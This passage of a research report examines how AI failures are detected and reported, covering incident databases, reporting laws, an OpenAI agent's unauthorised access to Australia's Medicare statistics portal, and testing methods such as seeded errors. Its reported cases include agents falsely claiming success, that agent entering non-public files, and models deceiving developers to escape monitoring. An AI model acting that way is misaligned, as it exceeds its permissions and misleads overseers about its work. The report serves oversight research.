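Both studies concern one system with one human operator. Wu and Claude classified the incidents without independent coders, and Claude also helped write the incident analyses and drafted both papers. Wu points out that readers can check the numbers against public records, but these are less useful for checking judgements about what caused an incident than for checking dates and test counts. Language models are good at writing coherent explanations, so these analyses need an outside reader more than most.

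Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, used a stronger method. They studied 1,642 traces, or records of complete runs, from seven frameworks in which several agents work on a task together. Their list of 14 kinds of failure, called MAST, has three groups: system design (44.2% of failures), poor coordination between agents (32.3%) and weak checking of the result (23.5%). Independent coders agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

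κ = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*).

If chance alone would produce 30% agreement, a kappa of 0.88 means that the coders agreed about 92% of the time.

MAST supports Wu in finding that checking steps were often superficial and that redesigning a system improved its results with the same model. But MAST's traces come from benchmark tasks attempted by models from 2023 to 2025. On a benchmark, the researchers know what a correct result looks like, whereas Wu selected failures that nothing had flagged. Neither study can estimate how often silent failures occur in everyday use.

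Later work suggests no fixed list of failures suits every system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examined agents that have different owners and keep private information. Some MAST failures, such as losing the shared conversation history, cannot occur there, while other failures arise only because the owners differ. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) derives a new list from each system's traces. It found 13 kinds of failure tied to agents' roles in one system and none in a simpler one. Wu's five mechanisms are broad enough to apply to other systems, but their relative frequency probably differs between systems.

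Agents often fail silently in controlled tests. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' reports with the state of a database in AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps. Among agents designed to announce when they had finished, 75.8% of failures were false claims of success. Language models that judged the runs tended to treat a longer series of actions as a sign of success, even when the agent had only read data. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 170 silent failures in 1,030 runs on security tasks, or about one in six.

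In *MAESTRO* (2026), several model-based judges also sometimes disagreed about what had gone wrong, even though they received the same final answers and the same correct answers. Checking the database, where there is one, is a better test than asking another model whether the work looks finished. Wu's problem is harder because there is no such database for a digest of themes from 290 notes.

Companies also rely heavily on people to find errors. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) collected data between April and November 2025. Of 31 survey respondents with deployed agents, 74% used human evaluation and 52% used model-based judges. Among 20 systems studied in more depth, 15 had no benchmark, and every team that used a model-based judge combined it with human review. Developers of an insurance agent learned of certain errors only when they led to financial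 losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

These figures describe current practice. They do not establish that human review catches most errors, because a company that relies on people to find failures will find them through people. *Wink* (2026) has a similar limitation. It sorted hundreds of coding-agent runs that users had marked with a "Dislike" button, so its results could not include failures that pleased the user.

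People will also read a smaller share of what agents do as agents do more. In the 2025 survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, but agents can now work for hours. As an alternative, *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes software that groups similar steps from many runs to reveal patterns, such as the same unnecessary step repeated across thousands of them. Dar considers the groups useful for debugging, but this is a security company's view of its own tool. The method also needs many similar runs, and an assistant with one user produces far fewer of them than a large company's agents.

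## Incident databases and reporting laws

Wei Wu published a detailed record of one assistant's failures. Few organisations publish such records, so anyone studying AI failures in general depends on public databases, which editors compile mostly from news coverage, and on reports that companies must file by law. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) calls the AI Incident Database the most comprehensive of these databases. The non-profit project began in November 2020 and had indexed more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025.

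### From event to record

An event becomes a recorded incident in four steps. Someone notices that something has gone wrong, links it to an AI system and reports it, and then an editor or regulator accepts the report. When a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, all four steps usually happen, because a crash has a time, a place, a victim and a vehicle. When a failure is gradual, any of the steps can be missing, and the failure then goes unrecorded.

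A failure is hard to notice when it shows up only in totals. Hoffmann describes voice recognition software that looked for cheating in an English test for immigrants to Britain by checking whether the same voice appeared on several recordings. Over three years it flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree before the testing company declared a result invalid, and they agreed on more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then cancelled visas and began deportations. A reviewer with one flagged recording saw an ordinary suspected case, and apparently nobody questioned whether 97% of candidates could be suspects.

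Arkansas introduced an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive, and many lost hours although their health had not changed. They complained repeatedly, but neither the state agency nor the software vendor found the fault until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the code. The code mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and had miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of recipients.

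Someone who suspects the software is at fault may have no reason to report it. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, point out that companies have little incentive to disclose problems they find during development, and that people who use AI at work without permission tend to hide it. A database editor also needs enough public information to describe what happened, and a complaint that a tool has seemed worse since the spring provides very little.

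Disadvantages at each step multiply. Suppose a sudden failure has a 90% chance of being noticed, a 90% chance of then being linked to AI, a 50% chance of being reported and an 80% chance of the report being accepted. Its overall chance of entering the database is 32%. If the chances for a gradual failure are 20%, 30%, 20% and 50%, its overall chance is 0.6%. These percentages are invented, but they show how a database could hold about fifty times as many sudden failures as gradual ones even if the two were equally common.

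### What editors have to decide

The AI Incident Database counts an event as an incident if it involved an AI system and somebody alleges that it harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, gives the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, which the database includes as a near harm. A separate category, the "issue", covers alleged harm that has not yet happened or that nobody has yet detected.

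The OECD, by contrast, counts an event as an incident only if an AI system's development, use or malfunction led directly or indirectly to actual harm. If harm could plausibly have followed but did not, the OECD calls the event a *hazard*. The Uber case would therefore be a hazard, so the two organisations' totals are not comparable. Paeth and colleagues expect "hazard" to become the usual word and plan to align their "issues" with it.

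The OECD's definition of an incident has an advantage for gradual failures because it allows an incident to be a series of events. Li and colleagues note that both databases they used define an incident as a single event, and one also requires it to be sudden. A harm that accumulates over months is therefore unlikely to appear in either database.

Even an editor who wants to include such a harm has trouble dating it. In the Netherlands, tax authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues could not establish when the relevant parts of the algorithm came into use. They also could not say when the harm ended, because some families had lost children to foster care. Any year an analyst assigns to this case will be misleading, and without a start date the analyst cannot calculate how long the harm took to detect.

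Editors also have to decide whether the Dutch scandal is one incident or thousands. One entry hides the scale, but an entry for each family would overwhelm the rest of the database. A chatbot that invents facts for a small share of its millions of users presents the same problem. The editors propose treating such events as *variants* if they have the same causes, similar harm and the same AI system as an incident already on record. Grouping variants keeps the list short and preserves a count of events. Grouping works less well for diffuse failures, because a person who sees one bad output often cannot tell whether it has the same cause as another.

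The hardest judgement is whether an AI system caused a harm, because nobody can rerun events without the system to see if the harm would still have happened. This was the difficulty with the invented football match in Birmingham. Some harms also appear only across a population. For example, the database includes a claim that YouTube recommended more election fraud videos to people who already doubted the 2020 result, but it is unclear whether any one viewer was harmed.

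A legal duty to report would not remove this uncertainty. Paeth and colleagues explain that developers may lack the facts too, for example because customers have modified the system or nobody kept the logs. They recommend recording the uncertainty openly. One classification scheme used with the database marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential", so that analysts can include or exclude the potential ones.

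### What analyses of the records have found

Hoffmann, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), studied more than 200 incidents and identified six mechanisms of harm. Three are intentional: systems designed to harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and *integration harm*, in which a system works as intended but causes harm in the setting where people use it.

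To check the scheme, Hoffmann classified a random sample of 200 incidents from the database. AI failure was the most common mechanism, accounting for 89 incidents (44.5%, 95% confidence interval about 38% to 51%). In 48 others, Hoffmann could not tell whether somebody had misused an existing model or built one for a harmful purpose. The confidence interval applies only to incidents in the database, so it does not show how common AI failure is among harms that were never recorded there.

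Integration harm is the mechanism closest to a diffuse failure. In 2016 Chicago's police began using ShotSpotter, a system that detects gunshots with acoustic sensors. It led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before. An evaluation in 2024 found that officers had become slower to reach people who called 911, and less likely to arrest a suspect when they got there. Callers could not have known that ShotSpotter was part of the reason for the delay. Detecting the effect required comparing response times over several years.

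Li and colleagues combined two databases, removed incidents that did not involve generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video), and coded the remaining 499 by hand. They could assign several causes to each incident.

| Cause | Incidents out of 499 |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 198 |
| Problems with collecting and processing data | 86 |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use | 80 |
| Hallucination | 56 |
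| Failure to meet the norms of the situation, such as producing gibberish | 36 |
| Improper use, such as professional work without a proper check | 23 |

In total, 301 incidents involved a problem with how people used the system, and most of the harm fell on people who had not used it, such as the subjects of fake pornographic images. Velázquez and colleagues had earlier studied 639 reports about AI in general and found that most harm fell on the person using the system. Li and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that generative AI causes a different pattern of harm. They may be right, but part of the difference could come from what journalists choose to report, since deepfakes of famous people are likely to attract coverage.

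Another weakness of the coding is that when a report left it unclear whether anyone had been harmed, the coders assumed that someone had. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down, the coders assumed that the decision was wrong. Li and colleagues also avoid claiming that any of these causes produced the harm, because public reports rarely contain enough detail to establish that.

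The coders listed overreliance as a harm in only one of the 499 incidents. They recorded at most two harms per incident, so they may have left it out in favour of more serious ones. Even so, the experiments with doctors suggest that overreliance is common, so the low count reflects how incidents reach a database more than how often people trust AI too much.

### Press coverage and missing denominators

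Hoffmann warns that a database built on journalism overrepresents incidents that attract attention or fit a current debate. This can make a rarer problem look more common. Suppose that 200 deepfake scams and 2,000 wrong AI summaries cause harm in a year. If half of the scams but only one in 200 of the summaries reach the database, it will contain 100 scams and 10 summaries. A regulator who set priorities from those figures would focus on the scams, even though wrong summaries caused harm ten times as often.

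Some harms never occur as distinct incidents. Hoffmann mentions how overreliance on AI affects education and how AI companions affect people's relationships. A school can measure a decline in writing skills over several years, but it can't date the decline to a particular day or prove it from one pupil's case.

The records also don't include how many times people used each system, so readers can't calculate incident rates from them alone. Hoffmann counted 279 incidents added to the database between the start of 2025 and the autumn. More entries could mean that AI had become more dangerous, that more people were using it, or that editors had worked through a backlog. If recorded incidents double while use triples, the rate per use falls by a third. Comparisons between products also require usage figures. A chatbot with 10 recorded incidents in 1 million conversations has 25 times the incident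 rate of one with 40 in 100 million, even though it has fewer entries in the database.

Specialised collections, such as Charlotin's of invented citations in court filings, can cover one kind of failure better because their editors know where to look. But they also don't record the total number of uses, so they can't give failure rates. Li and colleagues treat public incident records as a starting point for deciding what to investigate more rigorously. This is sensible because the records can prove that a kind of failure has happened, but not that another kind is rare.

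### Estimating the failures nobody recorded

An organisation that has two separate ways of finding its own failures can estimate the total number using *capture and recapture*, a method ecologists use to count animals they cannot see. To count the fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them and put them back, then take a second catch and see how many are marked. If few are, the lake must contain many more fish than they caught.

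Suppose users report 40 failures in a month, an audit finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The audit found 12 of the 40 that users had reported, or 30%. If it was equally good at finding all the others, then its 30 failures are 30% of the total:

*N* = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100.

Together the two lists contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different failures, so an estimated 42 remain unseen.

The estimate is rough because the overlap is only 12. A standard correction for small samples lowers it to 97, with a 95% confidence interval from about 65 to 129. The number of unseen failures could therefore be anywhere from about 7 to 71, so even a rough estimate is useful to a manager who had assumed there were none.

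The larger problem is that the formula assumes the two channels are independent. Usually they aren't, because some failures are easier for everyone to find. Suppose there are really 200 failures, 50 obvious and 150 plausible. Users find 30 of the obvious ones and 10 of the plausible ones, and the audit finds 20 and 10. If chance alone determines the overlap within each group, about 12 obvious failures and 0.7 plausible ones will be on both lists. The formula then gives

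(40 × 30) / 12.7 ≈ 95,

less than half the true number. It suggests that about 37 failures are unseen, when the real figure is about 143. Nearly all of the missing ones are plausible.

Dependence can also raise the estimate. If auditors skip anything that users have already reported, the overlap might fall from 12 to 6, and the estimate would double to 200 without any change in the system. Poor record-keeping also raises the estimate. If staff recognise only 8 of the 12 matching pairs as the same failure, it rises to 150.

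Li and colleagues drew on two databases. Applying the formula to the overlap between them would almost certainly give too low a result, because both depend heavily on public reports, and a failure that no journalist covered is likely to be missing from both. Adding a different kind of channel, such as a random sample of outputs that specialists check in full, lets statisticians estimate some of the dependence between the lists. But a failure that every channel is bound to miss won't appear in any list, so to account for such failures an organisation has to plant errors and count how many it catches.

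### What companies must report by law

Three sets of rules now require, or will soon require, developers to report certain AI incidents in Europe and California.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
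| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", in practice the most powerful ones | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents", mostly deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |

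Article 73 could cover some slow failures, because it includes harm that a system indirectly leads to. Software that helps decide who receives public benefits counts as high-risk, and discrimination can breach fundamental rights, so a repeat of the Dutch scandal would probably qualify. But the reporting deadline runs from the day the company becomes aware of the incident, so a provider that takes five years to notice a biased algorithm still meets the deadline if it reports the problem two weeks later.

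A different article of the AI Act addresses noticing failures, by requiring providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform after sale. For gradual failures, this duty may matter more than the deadline. Neither will have much effect for some time, because an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

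The thresholds also exclude harm that is spread thinly across many people. If billing software overcharges 100,000 customers by €40 each, they lose €4 million in total, but none of them has suffered serious harm to property. A regulator could add the losses together, but first somebody has to realise that the errors are connected.

The code of practice applies to models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It is voluntary, as Hoffmann notes, but it sets out how a company can meet the AI Act's binding duty to report serious incidents. The code asks companies to look for incidents in outside sources, including news coverage and social media, and to make it easy for users and business customers to report them. The code might have covered the flattering version of GPT-4o if OpenAI had reason to suspect that it had seriously harmed someone's mental health, but a general tendency to praise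 bad ideas would not have been enough.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the least suited to slow failures. It covers unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The only covered incident that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its own developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The legislature wrote the law for disasters, so it does not cover harm that builds up over a year in ten thousand workplaces.

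The months of degraded Claude answers and the invented digests in Wu's assistant would also have fallen outside all three sets of rules, even if somebody had recognised them on the first day.

European rules on medical devices are a better model. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of minor incidents if it could affect the balance between a device's benefits and risks. They must specify in advance how they will measure an increase and over what period. A similar rule for AI would require companies to count minor faults and uses, which would supply the missing denominators. It would still depend on someone recognising the faults, which is difficult when failures are plausible.

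### Ninety-seven days in Australia

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It accessed both public and non-public files. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament, and from the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026).

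| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access to the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and informs the national cyber security centre | 88 |
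| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 97 |

The direct harm appears to have been small. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, who called the impact "relatively minor" because the files held aggregated statistics and no medical records. OpenAI took 83 days to tell the agency about the breach, even though it should have been far easier to report than a gradual failure because it had a definite start, one agent and one company that held the logs.

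A 15-day deadline that started on 12 August would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email. OpenAI may have known earlier than 12 August, and a deadline would then have saved more time. But a reporting deadline could not have shortened the time before OpenAI noticed the incident. The company found it in a retrospective review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and Services Australia had not detected it.

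The email then went to a public mailbox for security tips and described a "security vulnerability", so it looked like a routine tip. Staff checked that mailbox once a day and opened the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. Albanese said the delay and the manner of the notification were both unacceptable.

The government was also slow to pass the news on. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls OpenAI's timeliness and method of disclosure "inadequate", but also criticises the official response. Agencies had well-tested procedures for malicious hackers, but these were not designed for an AI agent that broke in while doing research. Officials were unsure whether this was a new kind of incident, so they did not consider its wider implications early on. Reporting laws therefore depend on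 officials being able to recognise what kind of incident has been reported.

None of the three sets of rules would clearly have required OpenAI to report a breach like this one. SB 53 probably would not have, because nobody was hurt and the published facts do not suggest that the agent deceived OpenAI. If the portal had been in Europe, the code of practice might have required a report within five days. But OpenAI could have argued that the breach was not serious, and that a duty aimed at models on the European market did not cover an internal model.

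Australia now plans to require reporting of AI breaches and create a regulator, as The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reported on 10 November. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the plan includes "significant penalties". The government intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. PM&C recommends considering a duty to report more than breaches, within fixed deadlines. The duty would include "misaligned behaviour", meaning an AI system acting against its developer's or user's intentions. This would cover more of the events that precede a serious failure, but it would still miss failures in which every component behaves as intended, such as the delays caused by ShotSpotter.

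### Near misses in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance to descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

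Since 1976 the United States has had a confidential system for sharing such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send accounts of near misses and unsafe conditions to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts may contact the person for details. They then remove identifying information, add the account to a public database and alert the authorities to urgent hazards. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

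The system works because people gain something by reporting and their reports go to a body separate from the regulator. AI has no equivalent on this scale, although Li and colleagues mention that MITRE, an American research organisation, is developing a confidential incident repository. People who have caught AI errors would have much to report. David Cooper, the lawyer who found and corrected an incomplete citation before one of the Lexos filings, had no reason to tell anyone outside the case. A nurse who recognises sepsis in a patient the alarm has missed is in the same position.

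The comparison with aviation has limits. Unlike a pilot who narrowly misses a mountain, someone who accepts a plausible but wrong summary doesn't know that anything went wrong, so confidential reporting would mostly collect errors that people had already caught. It would be most useful for collecting suspicions, such as a tester's sense that a new model is slightly off, because several vague reports about one product could justify investigating it. Voluntary reports also can't provide a failure rate in any field, because nobody knows how many near misses go unreported.

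### Objections to wider reporting

Companies object to the burden of reporting, and a small firm that uses an AI product may not have the staff to investigate an incident within days. Asking for less at first partly addresses this, and Article 73 allows a provider to submit an incomplete initial report and add to it later. Hoffmann argues that governments should prioritize mandatory reporting because only a formal system can collect details of the AI involved, which most press reports omit. The developer can usually supply these details more easily than its customers can, so it is reasonable for the developer to do most of the work.

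Liability is a more serious obstacle, since a frank report can become evidence in a lawsuit. A company that fears this may write as little as possible or avoid looking for failures, which is easy to do when the reporting deadline starts only once the company knows of a failure. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. This makes frank reporting safer, but it also keeps the details from researchers and from other companies whose systems have the same fault. Publishing accounts without names, as aviation does, is a better compromise for near misses. For serious harm, the injured person's claim to know what happened should outweigh the company's interest in secrecy.

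Privacy is harder to protect in AI incident reports than in aviation reports. NASA can remove the name and flight number from a pilot's account without losing what it teaches. A long conversation about someone's marriage or illness may identify them even without a name, and the conversation is often the evidence. Reports could instead give the model version, the dates, the kind of error and the number of people affected, while the company keeps the original text in case an investigator needs it. Those details would be enough to spot a pattern, but often not enough to establish its cause.

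A wide duty to report could also overwhelm regulators with trivial cases. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If one in 100,000 users of a chatbot that size reported a fault each week, regulators would receive 5,000 reports a week about that product alone. Reading them at 15 minutes each would take 1,250 hours, or the full working week of about 31 people.

Discarding reports of minor faults would remove much of the evidence of a diffuse failure, which consists largely of events that look minor one at a time. A regulator could instead group similar reports, compare the number in each group with the number of uses, and read a random sample from each group. Suppose complaints about one kind of error rise from their usual 20 a week to 40. If the complaints were independent, chance would very rarely produce a jump that large, so it would justify an investigation even if all 40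 complaints were trivial. However, a news story could produce the same jump by prompting more people to complain about an error that already existed.

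## Testing the deployment instead of the model

Incident reports arrive only after someone notices a failure. A test can find the failure sooner, but only if it covers the part of the system where the failure arises. Suppose a clinic receives 10,000 messages a month from patients through its website. An AI assistant labels each message urgent or routine. Nurses answer urgent messages within an hour and routine ones within two working days, and they can change any label they disagree with.

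The company that sells the assistant tested it on old messages and found that it chose the right label 98% of the time. If that score holds at the clinic, 200 messages a month will get the wrong label. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that all 200 are urgent messages labelled routine. What happens to the patients who sent them depends on things the company's test didn't measure: whether a nurse notices the error, how soon, and what the patients do while they wait.

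### Three levels of testing

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides safety tests into three levels. *Capability* tests, such as the company's test on its old messages, examine the AI system and its technical parts. *Human interaction* tests examine the people who use the system. The clinic could give two groups of nurses the same 100 messages, one group with the assistant's labels and one without, and compare how many urgent messages each group finds. *Systemic impact* tests examine the institutions and society around the system. The clinic could check whether patients who write in a second language now wait longer, or whether people have learned to mention chest pain to get a faster reply.

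The framework's main contribution is to measure the same risk at each of three levels, since an effect may be visible at only one. An extra ten-minute wait would not stand out in any one patient's case, but it would show up in a comparison of thousands of patients. Testers can work at all three levels at once.

When Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations they knew of in October 2023, they found few above the capability level. Coverage was narrow even where there were many tests, with 60 of the 83 evaluations of how AI systems represent social groups covering only text. Some tests also measured the wrong thing, such as one for harmful stereotypes that counted innocuous word pairs like "Norwegian" and "salmon".

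That survey is three years old, and researchers have since run more human interaction tests, including the trials that gave doctors faulty advice. The framework only sorts tests into kinds, and its value for finding failures remains untested because Weidinger and colleagues did not compare products tested at one level with products tested at all three.

### Five layers and their indicators

The five layers of integrity that Kasneci and Kasneci propose are closer to a list of things to measure. The right-hand column shows some of their indicators applied to the clinic.

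| Layer | What has to hold | What the clinic could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Users can judge how well the evidence supports an output | Share of wrong labels that nurses accept |
| Control | Only authorised people can give the system instructions | How often a command hidden in a patient's message changes its label |
| Temporal | Safety lasts across sessions, stored memories and updates | How often a false note planted in one conversation affects a later label |
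| Organisational | The institution can still check, overrule and learn | Review time per message, and share of seeded errors caught |
| Ecosystem | The wider pool of information stays varied and traceable | Share of retrieved documents that AI wrote or whose origin is unclear |

The scheme adds to the three levels a check of whether the clinic can still correct errors, which an error count does not show. It also draws attention to fixes that help in one layer but do damage in another. For example, letting the assistant read documents that patients upload might make its labels more accurate, but the assistant could then treat text in a document as a command.

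Kasneci and Kasneci describe the indicators as illustrative and not universally validated, and they set no pass marks. Some indicators are ambiguous on their own. If the average review time falls from 60 seconds to 30, the nurses may have stopped reading carefully, or a new screen may show them what they need sooner. Measuring how many seeded errors they catch would help distinguish these explanations. The ecosystem layer is the hardest for a single clinic to use, because AI-written notes spread through medical records over years and across many hospitals.

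### Tracing how the clinic could harm a patient

Neither scheme explains how to find a dangerous combination of parts that all work. Kroll and colleagues focus on this problem, and their examples include the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem's good performance in a military tanker was enough to show that it was safe. The MAX version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and a series of fatal accidents followed. The company that sells the clinic's assistant would make a similar argument if it cited good results from a large hospital, where nurses watch the urgent list all night.

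Kroll and colleagues see promise in Leveson's accident model, STAMP, which treats safety as a matter of control across technology, staff and management. *System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) is a four-step method for applying that model before an accident happens.

The clinic first lists its *losses*, the outcomes it refuses to accept. The main one is a patient dying or suffering lasting harm because care came too late. It then lists the *hazards*, states of the system that can lead to a loss if circumstances are bad. The hazard in this case is an urgent message that no nurse or doctor has read within an hour. The clinic can control how long the message waits, but not whether the patient has a heart attack.

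Next, the clinic draws its *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the work and what feedback they get. The company controls the model and its updates, and the manager controls staffing. The assistant controls the order in which nurses see messages, and the nurses control the final label and decide whom to call. The diagram may already show a gap in the feedback. If a patient ends up in hospital after a two-day wait, the hospital writes to the patient's doctor, so the nurses, the manager and the company may never learn that the label was wrong.

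In the third step, the clinic looks for ways each control action could be unsafe. STPA uses four standard headings, applied here to the action "mark this message urgent".

| How the action can be unsafe | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | A message about chest pain stays on the routine list |
| Somebody takes it when it causes a hazard | So many minor complaints get the label that nurses cannot reach the serious ones in time |
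| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The label appears after the nurses have gone home |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The patient adds "thanks, no rush", and the assistant removes the label |

Finally, the clinic works out *causal scenarios*, the ways each unsafe action could come about. A team can find some of these through what Kroll and colleagues call a premortem, in which its members assume the project has already failed and list possible reasons. Chest pain might stay on the routine list because the patient called it "a bit of indigestion", or because an update changed how the model reads short messages. A larger set of test messages could reveal both problems.

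At 18:05 the assistant correctly marks a message urgent, but the nurses' shift ended at 18:00, so the patient waits until morning. The company assumed that somebody would watch the list at night, and the clinic assumed that the website told patients to call an ambulance. Testing the model alone would not reveal this failure, because every part works as its designers intended.

The clinic would do better to remove the hazard than to send evening messages to an on-call doctor's phone. If the website closed its message form at 17:00 and displayed the emergency number, no urgent message could arrive after the nurses had left, although some patients might wait until morning to ask for help. Kroll and colleagues prefer this kind of redesign to extra controls, but they accept controls that engineers derive from an explicit model of the system and keep checking against it.

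STPA takes little effort for what it finds, since a few people can do a first version for a small clinic without putting any patient at risk. But it gives no probabilities, so the clinic cannot use it to judge whether the evening gap or the polite follow-up will harm more people. It also covers only what the analysts thought to draw. Kroll and colleagues leave open whether the method suits models that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following written rules. They warn that people may take a completed analysis as proof that the system is safe.

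### Planting errors in the workflow

The analysis identifies the nurses' review as the last chance to catch a wrong label, and seeded errors can measure how well that review works. Suppose the clinic plants 50 urgent messages from made-up patients on the routine list over a month, and the nurses catch 35 in time. The catch rate is

35 / 50 = 70%,

with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 81%. If there are 200 real errors a month, about 60 get past the nurses. Allowing for the interval, the number could be anywhere from 38 to 88.

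The figure of 200 errors comes from the company's score. The clinic can check it by counting how many real labels the nurses corrected and dividing by their catch rate on the seeded errors. If they corrected 140 and their catch rate is 70%, there were about 140 / 0.70 = 200 errors, which matches the score. If they corrected 280, there were about 400 errors, and the assistant is right only 96% of the time at this clinic.

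Both estimates assume that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Suppose that 25 of the 50 were obvious, such as "crushing chest pain", and the nurses caught 23 of them. The other 25 were vague, and the nurses caught 12. If 160 of the 200 real errors are vague, the nurses miss about

40 × (2/25) + 160 × (13/25) ≈ 86

of them, instead of 60. The clinic should therefore report catch rates separately for each kind of error, even though the smaller groups make them less certain. For the vague messages, 12 out of 25 gives an interval from 30% to 67%.

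The best planted messages are based on the clinic's own past errors, with names and details changed. A made-up patient with no medical history is easy to spot. A nurse from another clinic could try to pick out the planted messages from a mix of planted and real ones. If that nurse does much better than chance, the clinic's own staff will probably recognise them too.

Planting errors also takes nursing time away from real patients. At four minutes each, 50 messages take more than three hours. A nurse who believes a planted message might send an ambulance to an invented address, so a supervisor has to keep a list of the planted messages and step in as soon as anyone starts to act on one. The clinic should never change the label on a real patient's message for a test, because that would delay the patient's care. It should also report results for the team, not for individuals, or nurses will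 focus on spotting the tests.

Staff would behave most naturally if they knew nothing about the test, but those who later found out would have good reason to feel deceived. Telling them the date would make them read more carefully that day. A reasonable compromise is to agree with staff that planted messages will appear throughout the year, without saying when. This may keep nurses more alert all year, which is good for patients, but the result would then apply only while the programme continues.

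The messages also need to be spread out. The clinic handles about 500 messages on a working day, of which 10 have wrong labels. If all 50 planted errors arrived on one day, the error rate would rise from 2% to 11%, and the nurses would soon notice. Spread over a month, the planted errors would raise the rate only to about 2.5%.

*Fault injection* extends Wei Wu's sabotage of automatic checks to the whole organisation. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend introducing controlled faults into realistic work to see whether the organisation detects them, limits the damage, alerts the right people and recovers. The clinic could disconnect the assistant for ten minutes while extra staff read every message. If the nurses' screen then shows an empty urgent list and no error, the nurses cannot tell the disconnection from a quiet afternoon. Kroll and colleagues describe a similar practice in large internet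 services, *chaos engineering*, in which operators deliberately cause failures in the live system. A clinic should begin with a copy of its system, since its users are patients.

### Evidence from incidents

Two studies from 2026 suggest that model tests do not cover most of what goes wrong, although both studies have serious weaknesses. If model tests did cover most of it, the extra work of testing the deployment would be hard to justify.

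*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children and assigned one main failure to each. It attributed 779 (59%) to the way people or organisations deployed the system, 297 (22%) to misuse, 196 (15%) to technical faults in the model and 59 (4%) to the handling of private data. The most common cause, with 398 incidents, was a system that broke the norms of its setting, such as expectations about what is suitable for a child's age.

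Despite its title, the study did not check any of these systems' benchmark scores. A model test might still have caught a problem labeled "deployment". Jiao and colleagues cite Snapchat's chatbot, which discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. A tester could have found that before release by telling the model the user's age.

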